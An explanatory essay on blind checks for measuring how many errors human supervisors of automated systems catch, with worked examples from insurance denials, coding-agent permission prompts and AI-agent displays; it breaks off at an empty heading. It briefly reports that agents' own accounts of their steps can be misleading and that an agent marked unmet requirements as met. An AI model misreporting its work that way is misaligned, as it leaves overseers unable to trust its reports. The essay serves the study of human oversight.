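# Blind checks as a test of what human supervisors of automated systems say about their own effectiveness

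## What supervisors of automated systems do, and what a blind check measures

Many organisations use software to decide insurance claims, rank job applicants, write and run computer code or steer cars. They usually also have a supervisor, a person whose job is to notice and correct the software's errors. How well the supervision works can be measured by the share of those errors that the supervisor catches. Organisations often judge this by asking the supervisors, or simply point out that they have some. A blind check is an experiment in which someone puts a case with a known error into the supervisor's ordinary work, without warning, and records whether the supervisor catches it.

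Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

### Reviewing, approving and watching

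A reviewer of outputs sees a finished decision and either lets it stand or sends it back. For example, in 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described an algorithm at the American health insurer Cigna that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. If they did not match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial, and the doctors signed denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. One claim denied that year was for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that the patient had needed it.

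Approving actions is a different job because the supervisor decides before anything happens. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that works through a programming task in many steps and can run commands and change files on the user's machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's agent by default asked for the user's approval before doing either, and that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. Users rejected whole plans much more often, 39% of the time. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's subscription plans have by default sent such approvals to an automated check, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

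The safety driver in a self-driving test car watches for a fault that may not come for weeks, then has a second or two to take the wheel. The driver has nothing to approve, because the car keeps driving unless the driver intervenes. A reviewer who needs another five minutes can usually have them, but a driver who notices a pedestrian late may not be able to stop in time.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how AI agents have changed the supervisor's task. Older systems gave the supervisor a single prediction or risk score to judge. For systems that write long texts or code, there is often no single correct answer to compare the output with. Agents also take intermediate steps (selecting tools, passing inputs to them, revising plans) faster than a person can carefully read them. Checking only the end product is a poor substitute, because the agent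 may have deleted a file or exposed private data along the way, and its own account of what it did can be misleading.

The person approving is usually also the person who wants the work finished. At each prompt, this user has to judge the next step as an expert would, foresee what it might break and remember what the agent has already done. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and a feedback loop that could follow. If developers train later systems on users' approvals, a tired user's hasty approval counts as a success, and training can come to favour output that is easy to approve without close attention.

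The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues gathers other people's findings and does not measure how many errors users miss. It addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, replying that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. That seems right, but it leaves open how well any particular user does the authorising.

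### From reduced harm to countable errors

In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy met for a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to work out what human oversight of AI is. In the resulting working definition, Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Their effectiveness is judged by "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". Supervisors can achieve this in three ways, each more demanding than the last. They can take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, detect its errors and decide whether to override them, or correct the bad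 outputs and leave the good ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either would alone.

Supervision is meant to reduce harm, but reduced harm is a poor measure of a supervisor. Harm also falls when the manufacturer improves the system or when the cases happen to be easy, even if the supervisor isn't paying attention. To know what the supervisor contributed, one would have to know how much harm would have occurred without them. Error detection is easier to measure. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the supervisor picks up cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to step in. On this view, each case either contains an error or does not, and the supervisor either objects or does not, so the outcomes can be counted. A significant drawback is that the count leaves out how serious each error was.

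A hypothetical insurer has a system that makes 20,000 decisions a month, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers look at every decision before it goes out and tell management that they catch at least 90% of the errors.

The share of cases that contain an error is the prevalence, here 100 in 20,000, or 0.5%. The share of the erroneous cases that the supervisor catches is the hit rate, which the reviewers put at 90% or more. An error that passes the supervisor unnoticed is an escaped error, and at a hit rate of exactly 90% there are ten of them a month. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases that the supervisor wrongly rejects. The reviewers have made no claim about it, so suppose that it is 1%. The month then looks like this:

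| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong | 90 (hits) | 10 (escaped errors) | 100 |
| Decision is right | 199 (false alarms) | 19,701 | 19,900 |
| Total | 289 | 19,711 | 20,000 |

The insurer sees only the 289 objections, not the full table. If it looks into them, it learns that 90 were justified, but it doesn't learn about the ten errors the reviewers missed, so it doesn't know that there were 100 in total. If the reviewers made 45 justified objections in another month, they could have caught 90% of 50 errors or 45% of 100, and their own record would not show which.

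The false-alarm rate has to be reported with the hit rate because a reviewer who rejected every decision would catch every error. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most objections wrong. In the table, the reviewers wrongly reject only one correct decision in a hundred, but fewer than a third of their objections are justified.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret when problems are rare. A flawless reviewer at this insurer would approve 99.5% of the decisions. The 97% approval rate for coding prompts therefore does not prove inattention, and Anthropic grants that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. Nobody can calculate a hit rate from an approval rate without knowing how many commands were dangerous.

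Driving does not come in separate cases, so whoever scores a safety driver has to choose a unit, perhaps false alarms per hour on the road, and decide how late a reaction can come and still count as a hit.

### What passes for evidence

A self-report is any statement by supervisors, or by their organisation on their behalf, about how well they catch errors. The insurer's 90% is the simplest kind, an estimate by the supervisors themselves. Such estimates can be far from accurate even when supervisors give them sincerely.

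Other statements serve the same purpose, though they barely mention errors. By signing a denial letter, a doctor attests to having reviewed the claim, but ProPublica reported that a Cigna doctor could sign fifty in ten seconds. A company can also declare that people make all the decisions. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* quotes the chief financial officer of UnitedHealth Group as saying that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and reports that Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles billing for healthcare providers, told TechTarget that this was technically true, but that the software chooses which cases reach a clinician and in what condition. Even if the insurers' statement is entirely true, it covers only who makes the decisions, and a clinician who makes every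 decision can still miss half the errors.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), compared such statements with practice at employers that use automated recruitment tools. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of these employers regarded the tools only as support for decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and picked the candidates themselves. But the evidence the ICO saw indicated that managers read the applications of high scorers and were unlikely to look at the rest, so the software had in effect decided on the low scorers. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals in which 37% reported that they automated rejections entirely. Such a survey can help show whether anybody looks at the applications, but neither it nor the ICO's comparison measures how many wrong rejections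 a reviewer would have found.

A lack of complaints is no better as evidence. In one corporate document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a denial from its batch system. If the invented insurer's customers appealed at the same rate and 50 errors went uncaught in a month, two or three would lead to appeals. Customers would hardly ever report errors in their own favour.

### Three properties of a blind check

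In a blind check, the tester knows the right answer beforehand, the supervisor cannot tell the test case from ordinary work, and nobody announces when it will come. Most checks contain a planted error. Some contain no error, and these control cases show how often the supervisor objects when nothing is wrong. Several familiar exercises look similar but lack one of these three properties.

An announced drill lacks the surprise of a real fault. If engineers tell a safety driver that they will trigger a steering fault some time that morning, they learn how he handles a fault when he is expecting one, which he isn't on an ordinary day.

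A training test uses cases with known answers, but the person taking it knows that every case is a test, and the test usually contains far more errors than real work does. A reviewer who finds 19 wrong decisions in a set of 20 has shown that she can recognise them. The insurer needs to know whether she notices one at four in the afternoon, after several hundred correct decisions in a row.

Ordinary quality sampling has the opposite weakness. It draws on real work and the supervisor need not know about it, but nobody knows the right answers until a second person works them out, and when errors are rare most samples contain none. Suppose the insurer re-examines 200 decisions that its reviewers have passed. The sample will contain no missed errors about nine times in ten if the reviewers catch 90% of errors, and about six times in ten if they catch only 50%. Finding no errors is therefore weak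 evidence for the reviewers' claim.

The ICO's *Human review*, a page of guidance on auditing AI systems, lists keeping a log of overrides and the reasons for them as one way to meet the regulator's expectations. Such a log records reviewers' objections but cannot record the errors they miss. The page also suggests, as an optional measure, "mystery shopping exercises" that give reviewers deliberately misleading information, which is close to a blind check.

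Anthropic has run a test with all three properties. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The command was caught by 143 testers, a hit rate of 13.6%.

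The 13.6% figure may not apply to other workplaces. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destroyed file would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published no false-alarm rate for the testers, so it is unclear how readily they refused harmless commands. Still, the 13.6% measures what people did at the prompt, and no one could have worked it out from an approval rate of 97%.

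The idea is much older than AI agents. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on patrol for submarines were surprisingly fallible, and their lapses prompted the systematic study of sustained attention. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent remarked that people had often proposed mixing artificial signals with real ones for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The stated aim of those proposals was to make the monitors more efficient, not to measure their performance. Airport security later adopted the technique by projecting images of forbidden items into X-ray pictures of real luggage. Mitchell and colleagues now propose it for AI agents, using "canaries", which are errors planted in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them.

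In a blind check, the invented insurer would plant deliberately wrong decisions in the reviewers' queue over some weeks. If the reviewers caught 30 out of 50, their measured hit rate would be 60%. If the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones, the best estimate of the real errors the reviewers miss each month would then rise from ten to forty.

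## Why supervisors misjudge their own effectiveness

The invented insurer's reviewers believed that they caught at least 90% of the errors, but a blind check could show that they catch 60%. They could have been honest and still wrong, because reviewers seldom hear about the errors they miss. A tidy explanation or a passed test can make them feel sure of a decision, but these are often present when the decision is wrong. Their attention also drifts when the software works well for a long time. When a manager or a regulator asks whether the supervision works, "yes" is usually the safest answer.

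### Most misses never come to light

Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of a month's 100 wrong decisions. They know about these 60 because they sent them back. They learn about any of the other 40 only if it comes up later, for example in a customer's appeal. If 5% of the missed errors come up this way, they hear about two. As far as they can tell, the system made 62 errors and they caught 60, or 97%.

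The same calculation works for any supervisor. Let h be the true hit rate and r the share of misses that later come to light. Of N errors, the supervisor catches hN and misses (1 − h)N, and r(1 − h)N of those misses surface. The hit rate that the supervisor sees is the number of catches divided by the number of known errors:

visible hit rate = h / (h + r(1 − h))

N cancels out. A supervisor with ten years of experience therefore sees the same inflated figure as one with a single year, only with more cases behind it. The table gives the visible hit rate for three supervisors of very different quality:

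| True hit rate | Half of misses surface | One in five surfaces | One in twenty surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 60% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 90% |

In the last column, a supervisor who catches 30% of errors has a visible record of 90%, the figure the insurer's reviewers gave.

Nobody can calculate the true hit rate from the visible rate without knowing r, the share of misses that surface. Measuring r would require a count of all misses, which is the number supervisors lack. A visible rate of 97% is consistent with a true hit rate of 94% if half of the misses surface, 62% if one in twenty does, and 24% if one in a hundred does.

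For health insurance, one in twenty may be too high. Cigna expected only about that share of people to appeal its batch denials, and someone other than the doctor who signed the denial may decide the appeal. If nobody tells the doctor the result, r is zero for that doctor, and the formula gives 100% for any supervisor who catches at least one error. Supervisors in some other jobs get better feedback. A safety driver learns immediately of a missed hazard that ends in a collision, but may never learn of one that the car happened to avoid.

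Wrong objections can raise the figure further. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the insurer's reviewers also reject 199 correct decisions in the month. If nobody tells them which objections were wrong, they may count all 259 as catches, and their record becomes 259 out of 261, or 99%.

The formula describes a supervisor who keeps a perfect tally and believes it. Real people do neither, and they may remember one embarrassing miss longer than fifty routine catches, which would lower their estimate. But even an honest supervisor with an excellent memory would misjudge their own effectiveness.

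### Feeling sure of a wrong result

Missing feedback may not fully explain why supervisors misjudge themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing their own results to 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each participant wrote six short functions with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the tests passed and they were satisfied.

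One function was meant to calculate a member's balance from charges and refunds. Its silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance equal to the full charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one and produced usable results, or 39%. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Average confidence was almost the same after successes and failures: 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second.

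The defects differed greatly in difficulty, but participants' confidence hardly reflected this either. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error. Only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, yet average confidence on that task was 4.08.

In four of the 43 failures, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to repair it. Participants therefore noticed about 45% of the defects, a little more than the 39% they repaired.

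Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 tasks this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, participants examined a risk that the task's requirements raised, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Five times they had this evidence but did not see what it meant. Checking takes effort and feels like supervision, which may be why it left participants so confident. One participant explained that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

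After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. The success rate on silent defects then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. But average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, and confidence still did not predict who had succeeded. The feedback seems to have made people better at finding defects without making them better at knowing whether they had found them. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants had also seen the outcome of only one silent defect, and a reviewer who received results every week for a year might learn more.

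The participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. They rated their checking an average of 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 where they did not. Because some people rate themselves higher than others whatever they do, the researchers also compared ratings within the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect but not the other. On average, these participants rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Thoroughness ratings also rose, though weakly, when participants spent more time or ran more examples than they usually did. However, participants who gave higher ratings overall did not tend to check more than those who gave lower ratings.

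A reviewer's report of being more careful than usual with one case is much more useful to the organisation than a general claim to be careful. Even the specific report needs some caution, since reviewers who have just found and repaired a defect may call their checking thorough partly because it succeeded.

The experiment has other limits. The participants were mostly intermediate programmers, on average 25 years old, working on short exercises, and at least one put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Also, a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 in one solution, unlike a claim to catch 90% of errors, can't be compared directly with a hit rate.

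### How a better display can raise false confidence

People are right to treat passed tests and a sensible plan as signs of good work, because they usually accompany it. But the tests have already removed the errors they can detect, so every error left for the supervisor to find has passed them.

An experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) shows how a display can add to this problem. The paper studied an agent that looks up information on websites to answer a user's question. Its standard display is a long log of steps with screenshots. In an initial study, one question was how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three arrived at the correct answer.

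The researchers then tested ways of summarising the log with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the initial study. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the process seemed to encourage this. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet. The questions differed between the designs, which may explain part of the gap.

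The researchers therefore built a new display around the checklist. It listed the question's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, showed the agent's assumptions, and linked everything to the evidence in the log. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so the user saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

Twelve new participants, all employees of a large technology company, then judged eight finished answers each, half of them wrong. They used the standard display for four answers and the new one for the other four. They were right 72.9% of the time with the standard display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, and that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

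Participants were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted when they used the new display, with an average rating of 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the standard display. With the standard display, they were less sure of these wrong answers than of the correct ones, which averaged 5.05. With the new display, the two averages were almost equal, at 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for correct ones. Asking participants which approvals they felt unsure about would therefore have given a manager some indication of which were wrong with the standard display, but none with the new one.

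These figures rest on only 11 accepted wrong answers per display, and the confidence interval for the rise in confidence runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks are responsible but did not test them separately. Participants who found an error also did so faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, so this evidence does not show that it is a worse tool. But an organisation that tested it by asking users how sure they felt would have concluded that it improved their supervision.

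### How well professionals rate themselves

Programmers in a laboratory may be unusual, so it helps to look also at doctors, who in several countries have to choose their further training partly by judging what they need to learn. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviews studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an examination, a simulated patient or an audit of their records. Of 725 articles, 17 qualified, providing 20 comparisons. Seven comparisons showed a positive association. In the other 13, the doctors' ratings had little or no relation to the outside measure, or an inverse one.

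Several of the studies found the least accurate self-ratings among the least skilled doctors and among the most confident. Young and colleagues, for instance, asked 50 Australian general practitioners how well they understood terms used in evidence-based medicine. The doctors then explained the terms to an interviewer who did not know their ratings. Their explanations rarely showed as much understanding as they had claimed, and never showed more. Robbins and colleagues studied how well doctors detect emotional problems that a patient does not mention, a task closer to supervision. Doctors who rated themselves as sensitive to such problems diagnosed more of them, which put the study among the seven positive results. But those who believed they were better at detecting hidden emotions were less accurate than their colleagues.

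Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of this evidence is mixed. The studies measured such different skills that the reviewers did not combine the results into one figure. In most of the studies, the outside assessors could have known how the doctors rated themselves. Many of the doctors were still in training, although the share of poor results did not seem to depend on experience.

Larger syntheses covering more occupations give similar results. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* combines 22 meta-analyses on abilities ranging from languages and sport to medical skills. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29, where 0 means the ratings carry no information and 1 means they rank people perfectly. Another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32. At that strength,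 self-ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' ratings of their own Python skills correlated at 0.34 with their success on silent defects. Their previous use of AI agents made no difference.

Self-ratings are more accurate when they concern a specific skill and when the task is simple, familiar and easy to score. A reviewer of standard insurance claims should therefore judge her own work more accurately than someone who approves a coding agent's actions in an unfamiliar programming language.

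But a correlation only shows whether people who rate themselves higher also perform better. If every reviewer overstated her hit rate by the same 30 points, the correlation would be perfect even though every claim would be wrong. The first article in the series *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* distinguishes resolution, which is knowing one's relative strengths and weaknesses, from calibration, which is knowing one's overall level. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* showed some resolution when they rated their thoroughness on different tasks, but their confidence was poorly calibrated. The insurer's 90% is a claim about overall level, so its accuracy depends on calibration.

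In the third article in that series, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why calibration is so hard. They argue that people cannot observe the quality of their own knowledge and have to infer it from other signs. These inferences are often reasonably good but err systematically. In memory experiments, for example, people overestimated how well they would remember something that was easy to take in. Those experiments did not involve checking software for errors, but the result fits what happened with the coding agent. Clean code with a clear explanation is easy to read, and a reader can mistake reading it easily for having checked it.

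### Attention fades when the system works

The previous studies lasted about an hour, whereas real supervisors spend months with a system that is nearly always right. Aviation researchers noticed decades ago that people monitor automation less closely once they rely on it, and called this complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured it with a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

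After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those using one with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. The problem therefore arose when people had other work to do and the system's behaviour gave them no reason to check it again.

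Many supervisors of AI agents work under these conditions. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One described giving an agent an instruction, doing something else and coming back only to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Someone who checks less after a run of good results may be acting sensibly, since checking takes time and the results give some reason to trust the system. But they then have to remember how little they checked before each approval, and the interviewees differed in whether they could. Some knew when they were being careless. Others might not notice when they were busy, and one realised it only when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

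A supervisor who does not notice a lapse cannot include it when she estimates her own effectiveness. She will remember the times she questioned everything and base her survey answers on those.

Interviewees said that a visible failure restored their attention, but in the experiment with the coding agent the effect seemed to be brief. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failed tests, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this finding suggestive, and the sample is far too small to establish that a single success undoes the effect of a visible failure. Only six people were in the group with a task in between, and if they had fixed one more defect, an ordinary comparison of the two proportions would no longer have been statistically significant at the 5% level. The functions also differed in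 difficulty, although the gap in fix rates remained when the researchers adjusted for that. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

Experience does not seem to protect supervisors from complacency. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found it in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to overlook a problem because the aid did not report it. This bias affected teams as well as individuals. An organisation therefore cannot tell how many errors its reviewers catch from their long service or from having a second person sign off. Errors are also harder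 to catch because they are rare in ordinary work.

### Jobs and liability reward a reassuring answer

The explanations so far assume sincerity, but supervisors also have reasons to overstate their own hit rates. A reviewer who tells her manager that she misses four errors in ten invites questions about her competence, and perhaps about whether the company needs her. The manager has little reason to press her, because a written estimate of 60% would be awkward in a lawsuit and would oblige somebody either to spend money on better supervision or to explain why they hadn't. A company that has told a regulator that people oversee its system also has little reason to press its supervisors for frank estimates.

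The claim can also be too vague to disprove, so that it reassures outsiders but commits the developer to very little. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, that developers frequently present a "human in the loop" as a safeguard. The developers often do not specify what this person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy.

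This cause has less direct evidence than the others. None of the experiments above compared what people say in private with what they tell an employer, so the argument rests mainly on what the parties stand to gain. Incentives can also lead people to understate their effectiveness, for example when a team that wants more staff describes itself as overwhelmed. And people can be overconfident without such incentives, since the participants who handed in defective code with a confidence of 4 or 5 had no job to protect. A promise of anonymity might therefore make the answers more candid without making them accurate.

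The people who answer voluntary surveys may also be better at their jobs than those who don't. In a study that Davis and colleagues reviewed, Claridge and colleagues asked 23 American surgeons to rate their own teaching. Trainees gave significantly higher ratings to the surgeons who did so than to those who did not. If supervisors behave similarly, even accurate answers would make the whole group look better than it is.

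### Approval rates, override rates and review times

An organisation that distrusts what its supervisors say may turn to its logs, but these do not measure the hit rate either. They usually contain the approval rate (the share of outputs that supervisors let pass), the override rate (the share they reject or change) and the time supervisors spend on each case. These figures look more objective than supervisors' own accounts because nobody has to be asked for an opinion.

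Three reviewers could each be given 1,000 outputs and approve 95% of them for different reasons. The first works with a good system and catches every error. The second makes little effort and rejects only outputs that are visibly broken, such as code that fails its tests. The third doesn't read the outputs and rejects one in twenty at random to appear to be working.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Approval rate | Hit rate |
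|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good system | 50 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Idle reviewer, poor system | 200 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 25% |
| Random rejections, poor system | 200 | 10 | 40 | 95% | 5% |

The second reviewer approves 150 wrong outputs and the third approves 190. The approval rate is 1 − ph − (1 − p)f, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs rejected) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs rejected). The approval rate alone is not enough to work out all three.

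When reviewers can only approve or reject, the override rate is 100% minus the approval rate, here 5%, so it adds no information. A fall in overrides from 5% to 2% after a software update could mean that the software improved or that the reviewers started to trust it too much. A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are vigilant. Ding and colleagues cite experiments by He and colleagues in which people who overestimated their own competence relied too little on an AI system's advice. Such people will override often, and some of their overrides will replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

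Checking a sample of the overrides is worthwhile because it would expose the third reviewer, most of whose rejections are wrong, but it would miss the second, whose 50 rejections are all justified. Ding and colleagues write that an approved output and a rubber-stamped one "are indistinguishable in the record".

An override rate can refute a claim when combined with other information. Suppose a separate audit of the software's raw output finds that 2% of its decisions are wrong, while the reviewers override 0.5%. Even if every override is justified, the reviewers catch at most a quarter of the errors, so a claim that they catch 90% cannot be true. An override rate of 2% would be compatible with the claim but would not confirm it, because the reviewers might have overridden correct decisions and missed the errors.

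A very short review can likewise show that a supervisor did not check properly, but a long one is much weaker evidence that they did. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, so they cannot have read each patient's file, whatever they signed. In the experiment with the coding agent, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But finding a defect itself lengthens the task, because people then have to repair it. When the functions are compared, the longer time went with fewer successes. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable function, where one of 12 succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the refunds, where nine of 12 did.

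In the study of the web agent, participants had to judge an answer but not correct it. They spent about as long on wrong answers they accepted as on those they recognised as wrong. With the standard display, they took 252 seconds when they accepted a wrong answer and 271 when they recognised one. With the new display, they took 234 and 230 seconds. A soft limit of five minutes per answer probably reduced the differences.

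More elaborate monitoring has not solved the problem so far. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded keystrokes, cursor movements, eye movements and heart rate. The amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish participants who fixed a silent defect from those who missed it, and eye movements and heart rate did not do so reliably. Participants who fixed the defect spent more of their time without typing, 62% against 43%. They may have been reading the code or thinking about the requirements, but software that ranks employees by activity would have ranked them lower for these pauses.

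## Building test cases that resemble real errors

To measure how many errors supervisors catch, an organisation needs cases that it knows, or can find out, contain an error. It can plant errors in the supervisors' queue, search their past decisions for real ones, or try to get a false case through the whole process. Regulators have begun to ask for such figures. A checklist from the EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, gives the error detection rate as an example of what to track in human oversight.

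### Three designs

If the invented insurer plants errors in its reviewers' queue, it can count the errors they miss as easily as the ones they catch, even when real errors are rare. But the result covers only the kinds of error the tester thought of, and it can't show how many errors the software makes.

In a blind second review, someone re-examines real decisions without knowing what the supervisor decided. The errors are real, but finding them takes a lot of work. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to an AI conference with the papers themselves and found 20 errors by the reviewers, or about 1.7%. Only 0.5% of the insurer's decisions are wrong, so a flawless second reviewer would need to read about 4,000 of them to find 20 errors. A real second reviewer will miss some errors, and any that the supervisor also missed will count as correct decisions,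 which makes the supervisor's hit rate look too high.

In a covert test, the tester submits a false case through the same channel as real ones. For example, a tester might pose as a customer and send an insurer a claim with a forged invoice. If the insurer pays, the process as a whole has failed, but the person supervising the software may never have seen the claim. If the insurer refuses, the software may have caught the forgery before anyone saw it. A covert test therefore doesn't give the supervisor's hit rate unless the tester can trace who handled the case.

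However, covert tests can reveal errors that never reach a supervisor. At the employers the ICO examined, testers could have exposed managers who ignored lower-scoring applications by submitting an excellent application in a format that the software scores badly. Planting errors among the high-scoring applications would not have exposed these managers.

### Choosing which errors to plant

The best place to start is the record of past errors. The insurer could collect known errors from appeals, audits and its reviewers' justified objections, sort them by type and plant each type about as often as it occurs. Sorting them takes judgement. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial case study of software defects, used AI to help classify defects by the human mistake behind them, but people had to check the results because identifying the mistake often required knowledge of the design.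 Some defects came from two separate mistakes, typically in different parts of the system, and a tester who changes one thing at a time would never plant an error of this kind.

Past records also contain only errors that somebody noticed. For example, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes automated checks for an AI agent, based on earlier failures. In an audit of 22 past incidents, such checks could block 87% of repeats but would have prevented none of the incidents the first time. The new checks also detected none of the four incidents that the developers had set aside for testing. Planted errors drawn from old incidents have a similar limit, since they test whether reviewers catch familiar mistakes.

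Omissions are especially easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. Litvak had created each of the seven missed errors by deleting information. Human reviewers may do better, but they too would have no wrong statement to notice. The insurer should therefore plant some decisions that leave out a relevant fact, such as a policy clause that covers the treatment.

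### Setting the difficulty

A tester can raise or lower the hit rate by changing how large the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers deliberately made some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos wrong, then had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Their overall hit rate was 44%, but a different mix of error sizes could have produced almost any figure between 29% and 55% with the same experts.

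The tester should therefore fix the mix of difficulty levels in advance and report the results for each level. Labels such as "subtle" and "blatant" are only a rough guide to difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors at three levels of severity in scientific papers, and cautions that the levels are not comparable between error types. A subtle mistake in a citation may be much easier to find than a subtle mistake in an equation.

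The tester can also measure how hard a planted error is to find. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) rates a planted software bug by the share of test cases that catch it, so a bug that few tests catch counts as subtle. For human supervisors, the tester could show each planted error to some colleagues who won't take part in the check and record how many find it.

### Confirming the right answer

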